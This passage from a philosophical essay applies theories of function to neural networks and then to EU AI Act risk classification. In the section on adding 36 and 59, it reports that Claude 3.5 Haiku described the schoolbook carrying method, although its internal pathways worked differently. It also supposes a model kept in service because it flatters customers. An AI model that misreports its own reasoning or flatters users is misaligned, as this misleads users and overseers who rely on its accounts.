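$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(w-1) = -2, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = 0 - 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.2$$

The gradient step changes the old value to 0.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. This alters one individual without selecting between variants, so the old and new values never compete. Garson discusses a similar process in the brain, Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when one nerve cell often activates another. He denies that Hebb's rule creates functions on its own, because it involves no competition. By the same standard, a gradient step doesn't create functions either.

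Engineers also do things that are plainly selection. During training they may save ten versions of the tumour network, known as checkpoints, test each on scans kept out of training, keep the best and delete the rest. Because only one can survive, each affects every other's chances. The survivor was kept because it flagged tumours better than its rivals, which gives it that function in Garson's sense. But this history explains only the abilities that made a difference to which checkpoint was kept. If all ten spot large bright masses equally well, that skill does not explain why this one survived.

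The difference between altering and selecting is smaller than these examples suggest. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a fictional credit-scoring network, SmartCredit, whose training amounts to making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have lowered the error. An engineer could literally do this by trying *w* = −0.2 and *w* = 0.2, finding losses of 1.44 and 0.64, and keeping the second value. That would be selection, and it would produce the same weight as the gradient step. It is hard to believe that trying both values would give the weight a function but calculating the slope would not.

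Garson argues that competition between synapses should count alongside natural selection in a theory of function because it does the same things: it separates functions from accidents, explains why something is there and sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet. The gradient step raised the weight to 0.2 because a higher value lowers the loss, so it arguably does all of this too, which is another reason to count it.

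Parts of a network can also compete during gradient descent. Suppose the output is 3*a* + *b*, the target is 1, the loss is the squared error, both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.05. One step moves *a* to 0.3 and *b* to 0.1. The output is now exactly 1, so neither weight changes again. Without *a*, *b* would have kept growing towards 1. If the engineers then prune the network, deleting its smallest weights to make it run faster, they remove *b* and keep *a*. Much the same happens on the rat's muscle fibre.

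The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a broader notion of function that does not require selection between rivals. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* summarises his view as allowing functions to come also from a past process of stabilisation, such as learning from feedback. Gradient descent fits this description because the error signal keeps changing the weights until the output settles where the error is low. The notion risks giving the small rock in the stream a function, since it too stays in place because of what it does. A defender can answer that nothing measures how well the rock holds up its neighbour and adjusts the rock accordingly. If stabilisation must involve such measurement and adjustment, it is the better test for the parts of a network, because it gives the same result whether the computer tries out two values or calculates a slope. For whole models, developers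 usually do choose between rivals, so Garson's stricter test is often enough.

### Functions for a network's internal states

Several philosophers have used training history to explain what the states inside a network represent. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* attributes a shared approach to Butlin, to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Goldstein and Levinstein. On this approach, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets that function from a process, such as training, that selected or stabilised it for carrying that information. So if training favoured a state because it carried information about grapefruit, the state represents grapefruit, and not merely the word "grapefruit". The paper's abstract proposes deriving these functions from deployment instead.

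The approach needs a way to distinguish what training favoured from what was there anyway. Godfrey-Smith illustrates this distinction with fruit flies, whose metabolism unavoidably makes them develop faster and become smaller adults in warm conditions. Larger flies resist drying out better. In one Middle Eastern population, the cool places are also the dry ones, so the flies grow large where size helps them. Around Puerto Rico, the warm places are the dry ones, so the same metabolism harms the flies by making them small there. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting size to dryness is not a function of the metabolism, even in the Middle Eastern flies, because that benefit does not explain why the flies have that metabolism.

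Many image networks have a comparable feature. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a network that can recognise a shape in one corner can recognise it in any other. This feature is useful for finding tumours, but training did not produce it and could not have removed it. If it has a function, that is because engineers chose and copied the architecture, which is a different history from that of the weights.

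### The layers of a language model's history

The tumour network's history is fairly simple, but a commercial language model has been through several processes, each favouring something different. After next-word prediction and fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. The company then sells access to the model, and keeps it in service or withdraws it depending on how well it does.

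Suppose a user asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and the model repeats the popular myth that it stays in the stomach for seven years. Whether this answer is a malfunction depends on which part of its selection history gives the model its function.

| Part of the history | What it favoured | Resulting function | Is repeating the myth a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | High probability for the text that really came next | Predicting how a text continues | No, if people usually write the myth |
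| Fine-tuning | Answers like the chosen examples | Answering as the examples do | Yes, if the examples correct such myths |
| Reinforcement from ratings | Answers that raters scored highly | Producing answers that raters like | No, if the raters believe the myth |
| Commercial survival | Models that customers went on paying for | Keeping customers | Only if it drives customers away |

Reinforcement from ratings is more plausibly a form of selection than the two earlier kinds of training. It resembles learning by trial and error, which Garson accepts as a source of functions. An animal tries several behaviours and repeats the rewarded one more often than the others. The model likewise produces different answers, and because their probabilities must add up to 1, making some more likely makes others less likely. Next-word prediction also shifts probability between words, but the model doesn't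 try anything out, because the text supplies the right answer. Commercial survival is most clearly selection, since models compete for the same customers and companies retire those that lose.

A theorist who wants one answer therefore needs a rule for ranking these histories. Godfrey-Smith offers one for biology, which ties a trait's functions to the effects that maintained it during recent natural selection, rather than to whatever first established it. This gives the right result for the basset's ears. For the language model, it ranks commercial survival first. If customers stay because the model flatters them, then flattery is its function, and a model that gives honest criticism is malfunctioning. A defender can accept this awkward result, because saying what a thing is for doesn't imply approving of it.

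Giving priority to the origin would instead favour next-word prediction as the system's purpose, since it accounts for most of what the weights contain. A homework helper that invents a plausible date might then be working perfectly. This seems wrong for the same reason it seems wrong to say a pet basset's ears are for hunting.

Another possible rule is to consider each feature of the model separately and identify the process that explains it. The model's grasp of grammar, for instance, comes mostly from next-word prediction, and its habit of answering politely comes mostly from fine-tuning and ratings. Biologists use the theory in a similar way, since they usually ask about the function of a trait rather than of a whole animal. This rule does not settle what the model as a whole is for.

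Millikan's derived functions suggest a fourth rule. A company uses a training run for a purpose, so the model might inherit its function from that purpose. But then the ranking would depend on intentions, and the etiological theory would add nothing of its own.

The feature-by-feature rule is the most convincing for parts of a model, and recent maintenance is the most convincing for the whole model. Neither follows from the idea that history determines function. Garson expects such conflicts in biology, where a trait may look like a failure by the standard of natural selection but be doing what learning shaped it to do. He concludes that we should be careful about calling anything dysfunctional. That is sound advice, but the user still can't tell from it whether the answer about chewing gum was a malfunction.

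### The frog's fly-detector

Even a single, simple history can leave a function unclear. Certain activity in a frog's brain makes it snap at flies. On the standard etiological account, as *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* presents it, similar activity in ancestral frogs carried information about flies and so helped those frogs leave descendants. Its function in frogs today is therefore to carry information about flies. But a frog will also snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, so the activity carried information about both. Some philosophers therefore say that the activity's function is to carry information about small dark moving things.

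The detector made a mistake about the pellet if it is for detecting flies, but if it is for detecting small dark moving things, it worked correctly and the frog was unlucky. More evidence about the past would not settle which description is right, because both sides can agree about everything ancestral frogs ate. The best argument that the detector is for flies is that swallowing dark things kept frogs alive only when those things were also food.

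The tumour network that learned to react to a mark from the cancer ward's scanner raises the same question, because the mark and the tumours appeared together in the training images. The radiologists' labels are a third candidate, since the training software compared the network's output with those labels and had no access to the tumours themselves. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour and labelled the scan healthy, training adjusted the weights to make the network less likely to flag it.

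The food in a fly helped to explain the frog's survival, but a tumour affected the network's weights only through its effects on the image and the label. Taken alone, the training history therefore favours the view that the network's purpose is to predict what radiologists would write. Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit is similar. Its programmers scored it against the verdicts of human credit assessors, so its training explains why it agrees with those assessors, whether or not they were right about who would repay.

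What happens after training can give the network the purpose of finding tumours. If the hospital keeps the network because biopsies confirm what it flags, then the network is still in use because it finds tumours, not because it agrees with radiologists. An etiological theorist who wants to say that a model is for something in the world, rather than for matching its labels, usually has to look beyond training to what happened when people used it.

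### Two identical files with two histories

On an etiological theory, the two files in the duplicate test can have different purposes because they have different histories. The hospital kept its file because it flagged tumours, while the chip maker kept its file because it was an exact record.

The difference lies only in why the whole files were made, kept and copied, since the two training runs matched at every gradient step. A philosopher who bases the functions of internal states on training alone must therefore say that the units in both files have the same functions. On this view, a unit that detects irregular edges would be for detecting them even in the chip maker's reference.

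Millikan imagines an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, and says that its heart would not be for pumping blood because it would have no history of selection. A weight file produced by random disk errors would likewise have no purpose, even if it found every tumour.

She argues that inspection can still be useful because, in the real world, nothing so complex and well organised exists without a history that gave it functions. Such organisation is therefore a reliable sign of purpose, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. For a neural network, this supports the conclusion that the file has some purpose, but does not show which one. Weights keep some traces of their training, but those traces would be identical in the hospital's file and the chip maker's file.

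## Purpose as a part played in a larger system

Causal-role theories define a thing's purpose as its contribution to the larger system around it. An inspector can often discover that contribution by taking the system apart and experimenting on it, without knowing what the thing's makers wanted or why people kept it, neither of which can be observed from a weight file alone.

### Cummins's definition

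The standard version of the theory comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). He argues that a thing's function explains what the system containing it can do, not why the thing is there. His example is the contractile vacuole, a tiny pump that expels excess water from some single-celled freshwater organisms. Marine relatives have the same pump, although excess water is not a problem for them. The pump is probably there for the same reason in both groups, but its function cannot be the same.

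His definition can be set out as follows. Let *x* be a part of a system *s*, and let *A* be an analysis of how *s* is able to ψ (do some particular thing). Relative to *A*, the function of *x* in *s* is to φ if and only if:

- *x* is able to φ in *s*, and
- *A* explains the system's ability to ψ appropriately and adequately, partly by citing the ability of *x* to φ in *s*.

To apply Cummins's account, an investigator chooses a containing system and one of its abilities, then breaks that ability down into simpler abilities of the parts, organised in a way that a flow chart could show. Each simpler ability that the explanation relies on is a function of the part that has it. For the heart, the system chosen is usually the circulatory system, and the heart's ability to pump helps explain how that system carries oxygen and waste around the body. Cummins also uses the example of an assembly line.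 If the line makes two products, a worker's skill may be her function in making one and irrelevant to making the other.

Cummins accepts that people often call a thing's intended use its function. He sets that usage aside because scientists also study things with no designer, such as brains, and things with an unknown designer, such as devices that archaeologists dig up. In 1975 he counted complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions may well differ.

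### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "36+59=". They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features activate which others.

They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

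In Cummins's terms, the containing system is the running network and the chosen ability is completing the sum correctly. The first pathway's function is to estimate the size of the answer, and the second's is to determine its last digit. Asking the model would not have revealed this, because when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

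The researchers could also test such claims by interfering with the network. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in some texts that contain no sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model correctly predicts. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

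The function of a feature depends on which ability an investigator wants to explain. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the model outputs 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting 9, but they also pass the 9 on to later features that multiply it by 3. If the investigator wants to explain how the model gets 27, the function of the 4 + 5 features is to supply the number to be multiplied. The push towards outputting 9 doesn't help the model get 27, so it is only a side effect, like the sound the heart makes.

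Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a kind of helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add *a* and *b* by manipulating the helices for the two numbers to produce the helix for their sum. Establishing what a model's parts are for therefore requires examining them, because knowing that the model can add is not enough.

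### One model in two products

The same procedure works when the model is part of a larger system. Suppose a company puts the open language model into a hiring pipeline. One program turns each application into text, the model scores the text against the job description, another program sorts the applications by score, and a recruiter reads the top ten. If the ability in question is reducing 800 applications to ten promising ones, the model's function is to estimate how well each applicant suits the job.

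In a tutoring app, the same weights receive a pupil's wrong answer and a page from the textbook, and return a hint. If we are analyzing the app's ability to get pupils to correct their own mistakes, the model's function is to explain what went wrong. The functions of its inner parts change too. The feature for 6 + 9 might help total an applicant's years of experience in the pipeline and help check a pupil's sum in the app.

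On this theory, a weight file that is not part of a larger system has no function, although its parts may have functions relative to what the network can do when it runs. Cummins similarly says that a whole organism has a function only relative to something that contains it, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

This is the most encouraging of the three families of theory for an inspector, because once somebody has named a larger system and one of its abilities, the remaining questions are about how the system works. An engineer could replace the model's scores with random numbers and see whether the shortlist gets worse, without interviewing the designers or reconstructing the training run.

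But someone still has to choose which system and which ability to explain. Suppose the pipeline also keeps people with career gaps off the shortlist, because the model gives them lower scores. An auditor explaining this exclusion will find that, relative to it, the model's function is to mark down career gaps, while a recruiter explaining how the pipeline finds suitable people will find a different function. Both can examine the same code and weights equally carefully without making a mistake, because nothing in the code or weights makes one ability the right one to explain.

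### Too many functions

Many critics think this dependence on the investigator's interests makes functions too easy to acquire. According to Weber's *Causal Role Theories* (2026), the implication they dislike most is that the heart's function would be to make thumping noises if investigators wanted to understand the sounds of the circulation. Millikan objected that rain clouds would have the function of watering crops, since rain helps explain how crops grow.

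Cummins anticipated the complaint about the heart. He thinks an analysis is more worth giving the more the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability they explain and different in kind from it, and the more complex the organisation the parts need to produce it. By these standards, explaining the noise of the circulation by the noises of its parts does badly, and explaining addition by a rough estimate and a memorised table of last digits does much better. Cummins admits that the difference is one of degree and that philosophers may find this disappointing.

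Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, considers these standards too vague and proposes restricting the theory to mechanisms, meaning things whose parts act on one another in an organised way to produce regular changes. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Swapping the heart and the kidneys would be fatal, but stirring the gin does not change its volume. Whether a weight file passes this test depends on which ability is being explained. It passes for the network's ability to add, since shuffling the weights would destroy that ability. Each weight also adds a couple of bytes to the file's size, but shuffling the weights would not change the total, so no weight has the function of taking up disk space.

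The restriction removes trivial functions, but excluding applicants with career gaps still counts as a function, because the pipeline excludes them through the same organised steps by which it finds suitable ones. Paul Davies, a later supporter of Cummins, requires the containing system to be organised hierarchically, as the pipeline is. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, concludes that even with this condition, nearly any effect in a minimally complex system can count as a function.

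In *Functional Sense of Mechanism*, Garson discusses a stricter sense of the word, in which every mechanism serves a function. This sense would exclude more, and the career-gap filter might not count as a mechanism. But anyone who used it to decide which systems have functional parts would first need another way to tell what each system is for.

Craver's later work suggests accepting that there are many functions. *The relationship between biological function and teleology* summarises his 2013 view that explanations of one thing from different perspectives answer different questions and complement each other. A researcher might ask how the hiring model came to score applicants as it does, how its parts produce a score, or what the score does for the pipeline. On this view, it is not a problem that the recruiter and the auditor find different functions, because they asked different questions.

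*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that this reply has a drawback, because if functions depend on perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism. In the hiring example, the investigator's perspective would then determine whether the pipeline ends at the sorted list, includes the recruiter, or includes applicants who have learned to write for the model. Weber discusses attempts to keep some dependence on interests while treating biological functions as objective features of organisms. A hiring pipeline's function is harder to settle in that way, because the pipeline lacks an organism's fairly clear boundaries and stake in staying alive.

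The reply is still right for someone who wants to understand or repair a system. It does not help a regulator who needs to base a company's duties on one purpose, because the company will prefer the recruiter's analysis and a rejected applicant will prefer the auditor's.

### Parts that stop working

Cummins's definition requires that a part be able to perform its function, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping and cannot be failing at it. The same is true of the corrupted unit in the tumour network. Bourgeois says we can use the theory to identify only what something functions *as*, never the function *of* that thing. He thinks this makes the theory awkward for medicine and engineering, where people routinely judge performance.

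Some supporters accept the result. Christopher Boorse says that a can-opener that opens no cans may have the intended or typical function of opening them, but does not have that function without qualification. By the same reasoning, a hiring model that returned the same score for everyone would have no function in finding suitable applicants. The company would have a right to complain, but only because the model did not do what the company wanted.

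A better answer starts from the fact that every ability depends on certain conditions. A failing heart may pump well enough with medication. It still has an ability that matters to the circulation, but it needs more help than a healthy heart to use it. Similarly, a tutoring model might add correctly only when instructed to write out every step. If people expect it to add without that help, they can call it defective and still say that adding is its function in the app.

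This allows for malfunction without abandoning Cummins's definition. But how much help is normal depends on the designers' specifications, other models or past versions, not on the defective model alone. There must also be a limit on what counts as help, as with Koslicki's repairs, because otherwise overwriting the weights would count.

*Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a goal-contribution account, which counts only contributions to goals as functions. The account applies to both organisms and artifacts, and does not require knowing a thing's history. It also implies that a part should work as fast as the goals require in the circumstances. A model that scored one application a day would be malfunctioning in a pipeline that must process 800 by Friday. But the company sets the deadline, so in this case the standard comes from people's intentions.

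### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management theorist Stafford Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. In a 2001 address in Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called "the purpose of a system is what it does" a basic dictum. He thought it a better starting point for understanding a system than assumptions about good intentions. *POSIWID*, an essay named after the slogan's initials, quotes his remark that there is no point in saying that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

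Like Cummins's theory, Beer's slogan gives no weight to intentions. But Beer assigns a purpose to a whole system, whether or not it is part of something larger, and he does not make that purpose relative to a chosen ability. He therefore has no obvious way to separate what the system is for from everything else it does.

Some people take the slogan literally. In *Systems* (2024), Anil Dash recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce, and says that the machine is never broken. On this view, if the tutoring app invents historical dates, it was designed to invent them.

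The writer Scott Alexander objects to such uses in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, and he thinks it is useful to be able to say that only carrying passengers is their purpose. He imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. The department also transports people and emits carbon dioxide, but its purpose is plainly different from the bus system's.

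Alexander also rejects Beer's remark about constant failure. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep out Israeli agents, but someone who knows it is trying to keep them out can predict that it will interview security staff and intercept messages. Someone who judged its purpose only by its results would have no reason to expect this. Likewise, an AI system's failures can be less informative than the efforts its builders keep making.

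The slogan's defenders often make a narrower claim, that if the people in charge know what a system does and keep it anyway, they have accepted the results. One of Alexander's readers suggests that Beer, a management consultant, met many clients who defended a failing system by repeating its official aim. Alexander agrees that persistent failure is a reason to consider a hidden purpose, but says that difficult problems and conflicting interests can also explain the failure.

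The slogan, then, is sound as advice about evidence. If a company learns that its pipeline excludes people with career gaps and leaves it unchanged for two years, an investigator should ask whether the company wants them excluded. But the company might merely tolerate the exclusion because a replacement would be expensive. Accepting an effect is different from having it as a purpose. A patient may accept a medicine's side effects, for example, without taking the medicine to produce them.

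It is also unclear which system the slogan is about. Alexander points out that a housing office might make homes slightly cheaper while the government as a whole makes them more expensive. Similarly, a language model may score each applicant fairly while the pipeline it is part of rejects people for applying late, because a sorting program discards every application submitted after noon.

### Two identical files in two systems

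In the duplicate test, the hospital's file and the chip maker's file have exactly the same abilities. On a causal-role theory, they differ in function only because they are parts of different systems. The hospital's file helps a scan-reading system find tumours, while the chip maker's file helps a testing system detect faulty processors by supplying an exact pattern for comparison.

If the two groups exchanged files overnight, each file would take on the other's function. The file now in the hospital would be for flagging tumours, even though it had only ever been used as a reference. An etiological theorist would say that it was still a reference, which the hospital had put to a new use. Even a file produced by random disk errors, which has no purpose on Millikan's theory, would gain a function once a hospital relied on it. In a similar case from Cummins, a stone fell onto a mosaic when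 a building collapsed, and local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, though nobody put it there for that purpose.

The same analysis explains how the network turns a scan into a score in both files, so the units in both have the same functions relative to that ability. But a unit that responds to irregular edges has no edge-detecting function relative to the chip maker's ability to detect faulty processors, because its weights matter there only as digits to compare.

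## How the EU AI Act turns a stated purpose into a risk class

On a causal-role theory, a recruiter and a rejected applicant could give different answers about what the hiring model is for and both be right, but a regulator needs a single answer. Under the EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, that answer comes mostly from what the provider has stated. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

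Much of what the Act requires depends on a system's risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or none. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties short of a ban. They must manage risks, check their training data, allow for human oversight, and show that the system meets the rules before they sell it. A provider goes through four steps to determine whether a system is high-risk.

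### Is it an AI system?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The tumour network meets this definition once it has an interface and a computer to run on. A line of code that rejects loan applications below a set income does not, because a programmer wrote the rule and the program infers nothing. A weight file alone doesn't qualify either, because the Act's preamble treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Sun and colleagues make nearly the same distinction.

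This step depends on the system's design and abilities. An engineer could complete it with the code and a running copy, without knowing what anyone wanted the system for. The method is like Cummins's, but it
 yields a category, not yet a function. The definition mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but according to the preamble, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. For example, the chess program in the children's toy has the objective of winning, though its purpose is to amuse a child.

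### What is its intended purpose?

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising and sales material, statements and technical documentation. The relevant facts at this step are therefore in those documents.

This definition is an intentional theory, but narrower than Neander's, because the intention has to appear in the provider's materials. It is close to a use plan because it mentions context and conditions. It covers documents such as a manual with instructions for radiologists to look again at every scan scoring above 0.3.

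Houkes and Vermaas also require a justified belief that the object can serve its purpose, but Article 3(12) does not. The program sold for judging honesty from a photograph gets that purpose from its brochure, even if it has never worked. This is sensible in a safety law, since people can lose jobs because of a lie detector that doesn't work.

Sales material also counts, so a provider can't set the purpose with a label alone. The applicant-ranking program marked "for research only" still has hiring as a purpose if the company's sales presentations promote that use. The sleep tracker that secretly collects recordings from bedrooms is a harder case, because every document the company issues describes a sleep tracker. On a literal reading, that is its intended purpose. Investigators might find the real aim in internal emails, but emails are not on the Act's list of sources. Investigators would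 probably have a stronger case under fraud or data protection law.

### Does the purpose make the system high-risk?

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

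The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that groups lift passengers by floor to shorten their wait fails the first test because its purpose is convenience. But it meets the second if a fault in it could open the doors between floors, whatever purpose the provider stated. The second test resembles a causal-role theory because an engineer applies it by working out how the lift's safety depends on the software.

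The other route is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Most entries cover systems "intended to be used" for some task. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Someone compares the documents from the previous step with this list, so the theory of purpose is still based on intention.

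Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. In the hiring pipeline that cut 800 applications to ten, a recruiter chose among the ten, but no human read the other 790. Splitting the work between programs may not keep a tool out of the high-risk class either. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft extends to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Here the Commission's reasoning moves towards causal roles, because the classification depends on how the parts contribute to a larger process.

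A system's design can also affect its classification. *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), from the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy organisations, examines how the draft treats systems intended to influence elections. It reports that the draft leaves out general recommender systems that happen to recommend political content, although these may well sway opinions, and general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice. Such a refusal is part of the system's behaviour, so anyone can check it by asking the chatbot how to vote.

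### Does an exception apply?

Article 6(3) lets some systems out of the Annex III route if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. It has four grounds, which in a personnel department might cover systems like these:

- A narrow procedural task, such as turning applications in different formats into a standard table.
- Improving the result of work a person has already done, such as correcting the grammar of a finished rejection letter.
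- Detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's judgment unless someone properly reviews it.
- Preparing for an assessment, such as translating applicants' certificates.

All four grounds describe both what a system is intended to do and its place in a larger process. Asking how much a hiring program contributes to deciding who gets the job fits Cummins's account of function.

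A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well that person will work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on a legal blog, gives the example of a system that checks a recruiter's decisions for departures from past patterns in light of the recruiter's personal characteristics. The system might fit the third ground for exemption, but it is still high-risk because it profiles the recruiter. This rule depends on what the system does with the data, so a provider can't avoid it by describing the purpose differently.

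A provider that relies on an exception has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

### Misuse and new providers

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a radiologist might stop examining scans that the tumour network scores below 0.3, despite instructions in the manual to read them all.

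To identify such misuse, a provider has to consider what the system can do and how tired or hurried people behave. Foreseeable misuse alone does not ordinarily make a system high-risk, but if the system is already high-risk, its provider must assess the risks from that misuse as well as those from proper use. Houkes and Vermaas separate proper use from other use in a similar way, but in their account a community decides which plan is standard, while under the Act the provider decides.

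Under Article 25(1)(c), a party other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This applies to general-purpose systems too, and it applies even if the party leaves the model's weights unchanged. Houkes and Vermaas would likewise count such a party as a designer if it teaches the new use to others.

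It is less clear whether a customer has modified a system's purpose or merely misused the system, because Article 3(12) ties the purpose to the provider's own materials. A personnel department that writes screening instructions for a general assistant and trains its recruiters to follow them has given the assistant a new use plan, and Article 25(1)(c) seems intended for such cases. A recruiter who pastes in a single CV seems closer to misusing the assistant. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the distinction.

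Article 25(1)(c) probably does not apply to the manager who bought the tumour network to grade radiologists, even though Annex III covers the evaluation of workers. The provision is limited to systems that were not already high-risk, and the network probably was, as a medical device. The manager's hospital might still become a provider under Article 25(1)(b), which covers substantial modifications, because the Act defines these to include changes to the purpose for which a system was assessed.

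When a system's provider changes, the original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one. The Digital Omnibus details this duty, which includes sharing documentation and known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the documents can therefore determine whether the original provider has to help the new one, as well as the system's risk class.

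### The separate track for general-purpose models

These four steps apply to AI systems, so they don't classify the open language model itself. The Act covers models in a separate chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

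Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It does not refer to the model's purpose, so a laboratory that released such a model "for poetry only" would still have released a general-purpose model. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

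Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses computing power as a rough marker. Its guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models count a model as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For a typical language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

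where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. If the open language model has 8 billion weights and trained on 10 trillion fragments, then *C* is about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or 4.8 × 10²³. That is nearly five times the marker.

The marker can give the wrong result, in which case the definition applies. In the guidelines' example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, because it can do just one narrow kind of task.

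Article 51 sets a second threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, so its provider must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The 8-billion-weight model would need about 21 times as much training computation to reach the threshold.

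This track depends on abilities and uses training history as a proxy for them. That history covers only how much arithmetic the training took, whereas an etiological theorist would need to know which effects the training favoured. The track also differs from a causal-role theory because nobody has to name a larger system. It avoids the question of function altogether. A law that regulated anchors in this way would cover everything heavy enough to hold a boat, including Dennett's mainframe computer.

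The two tracks also differ on who becomes a provider. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company can become the provider of a high-risk system just by changing the system's purpose. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, with an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small fine-tuning run that turns the open language model into an applicant-ranker would fall far below that threshold, but the company would still be the provider of the hiring system it built.

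### When the documents set no limits

The model inside a general-purpose system falls under the Act's rules for models, but the system itself still needs a risk class, which depends on its intended purpose. Many providers describe their assistants as useful for almost anything.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, discuss intended purpose in paragraphs 10 to 14. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should unambiguously describe the system's functionalities and every use they intend for it.

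Paragraph 12 covers providers whose materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would deem the intended purpose of such a system to include high-risk uses, making the system high-risk. This applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

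Because the purpose is "deemed", hiring can be one of a general assistant's purposes under paragraph 12 even if its provider never thought about hiring. The documents are still the starting point, but where they leave the purpose open, the system's abilities and predictable uses now determine it. The closest philosophical view is an intentional theory that treats a maker as intending whatever the maker could foresee and did not rule out. Neander's theory doesn't go that far, and it is debatable whether Article 3(12) does.

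When a recruiter uses a general assistant to rank applicants, the provider's materials determine whether this predictable use falls within the intended purpose. If they consistently exclude hiring, the use is foreseeable misuse and falls outside that purpose. If they don't mention hiring, the same use of the same software falls within it. Silence therefore counts against the provider, presumably by design, since the provider can easily address hiring in its materials.

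The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may be hard to meet, because many providers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. Such a provider may not be able to avoid the high-risk class by adding an exclusion to its terms of service.

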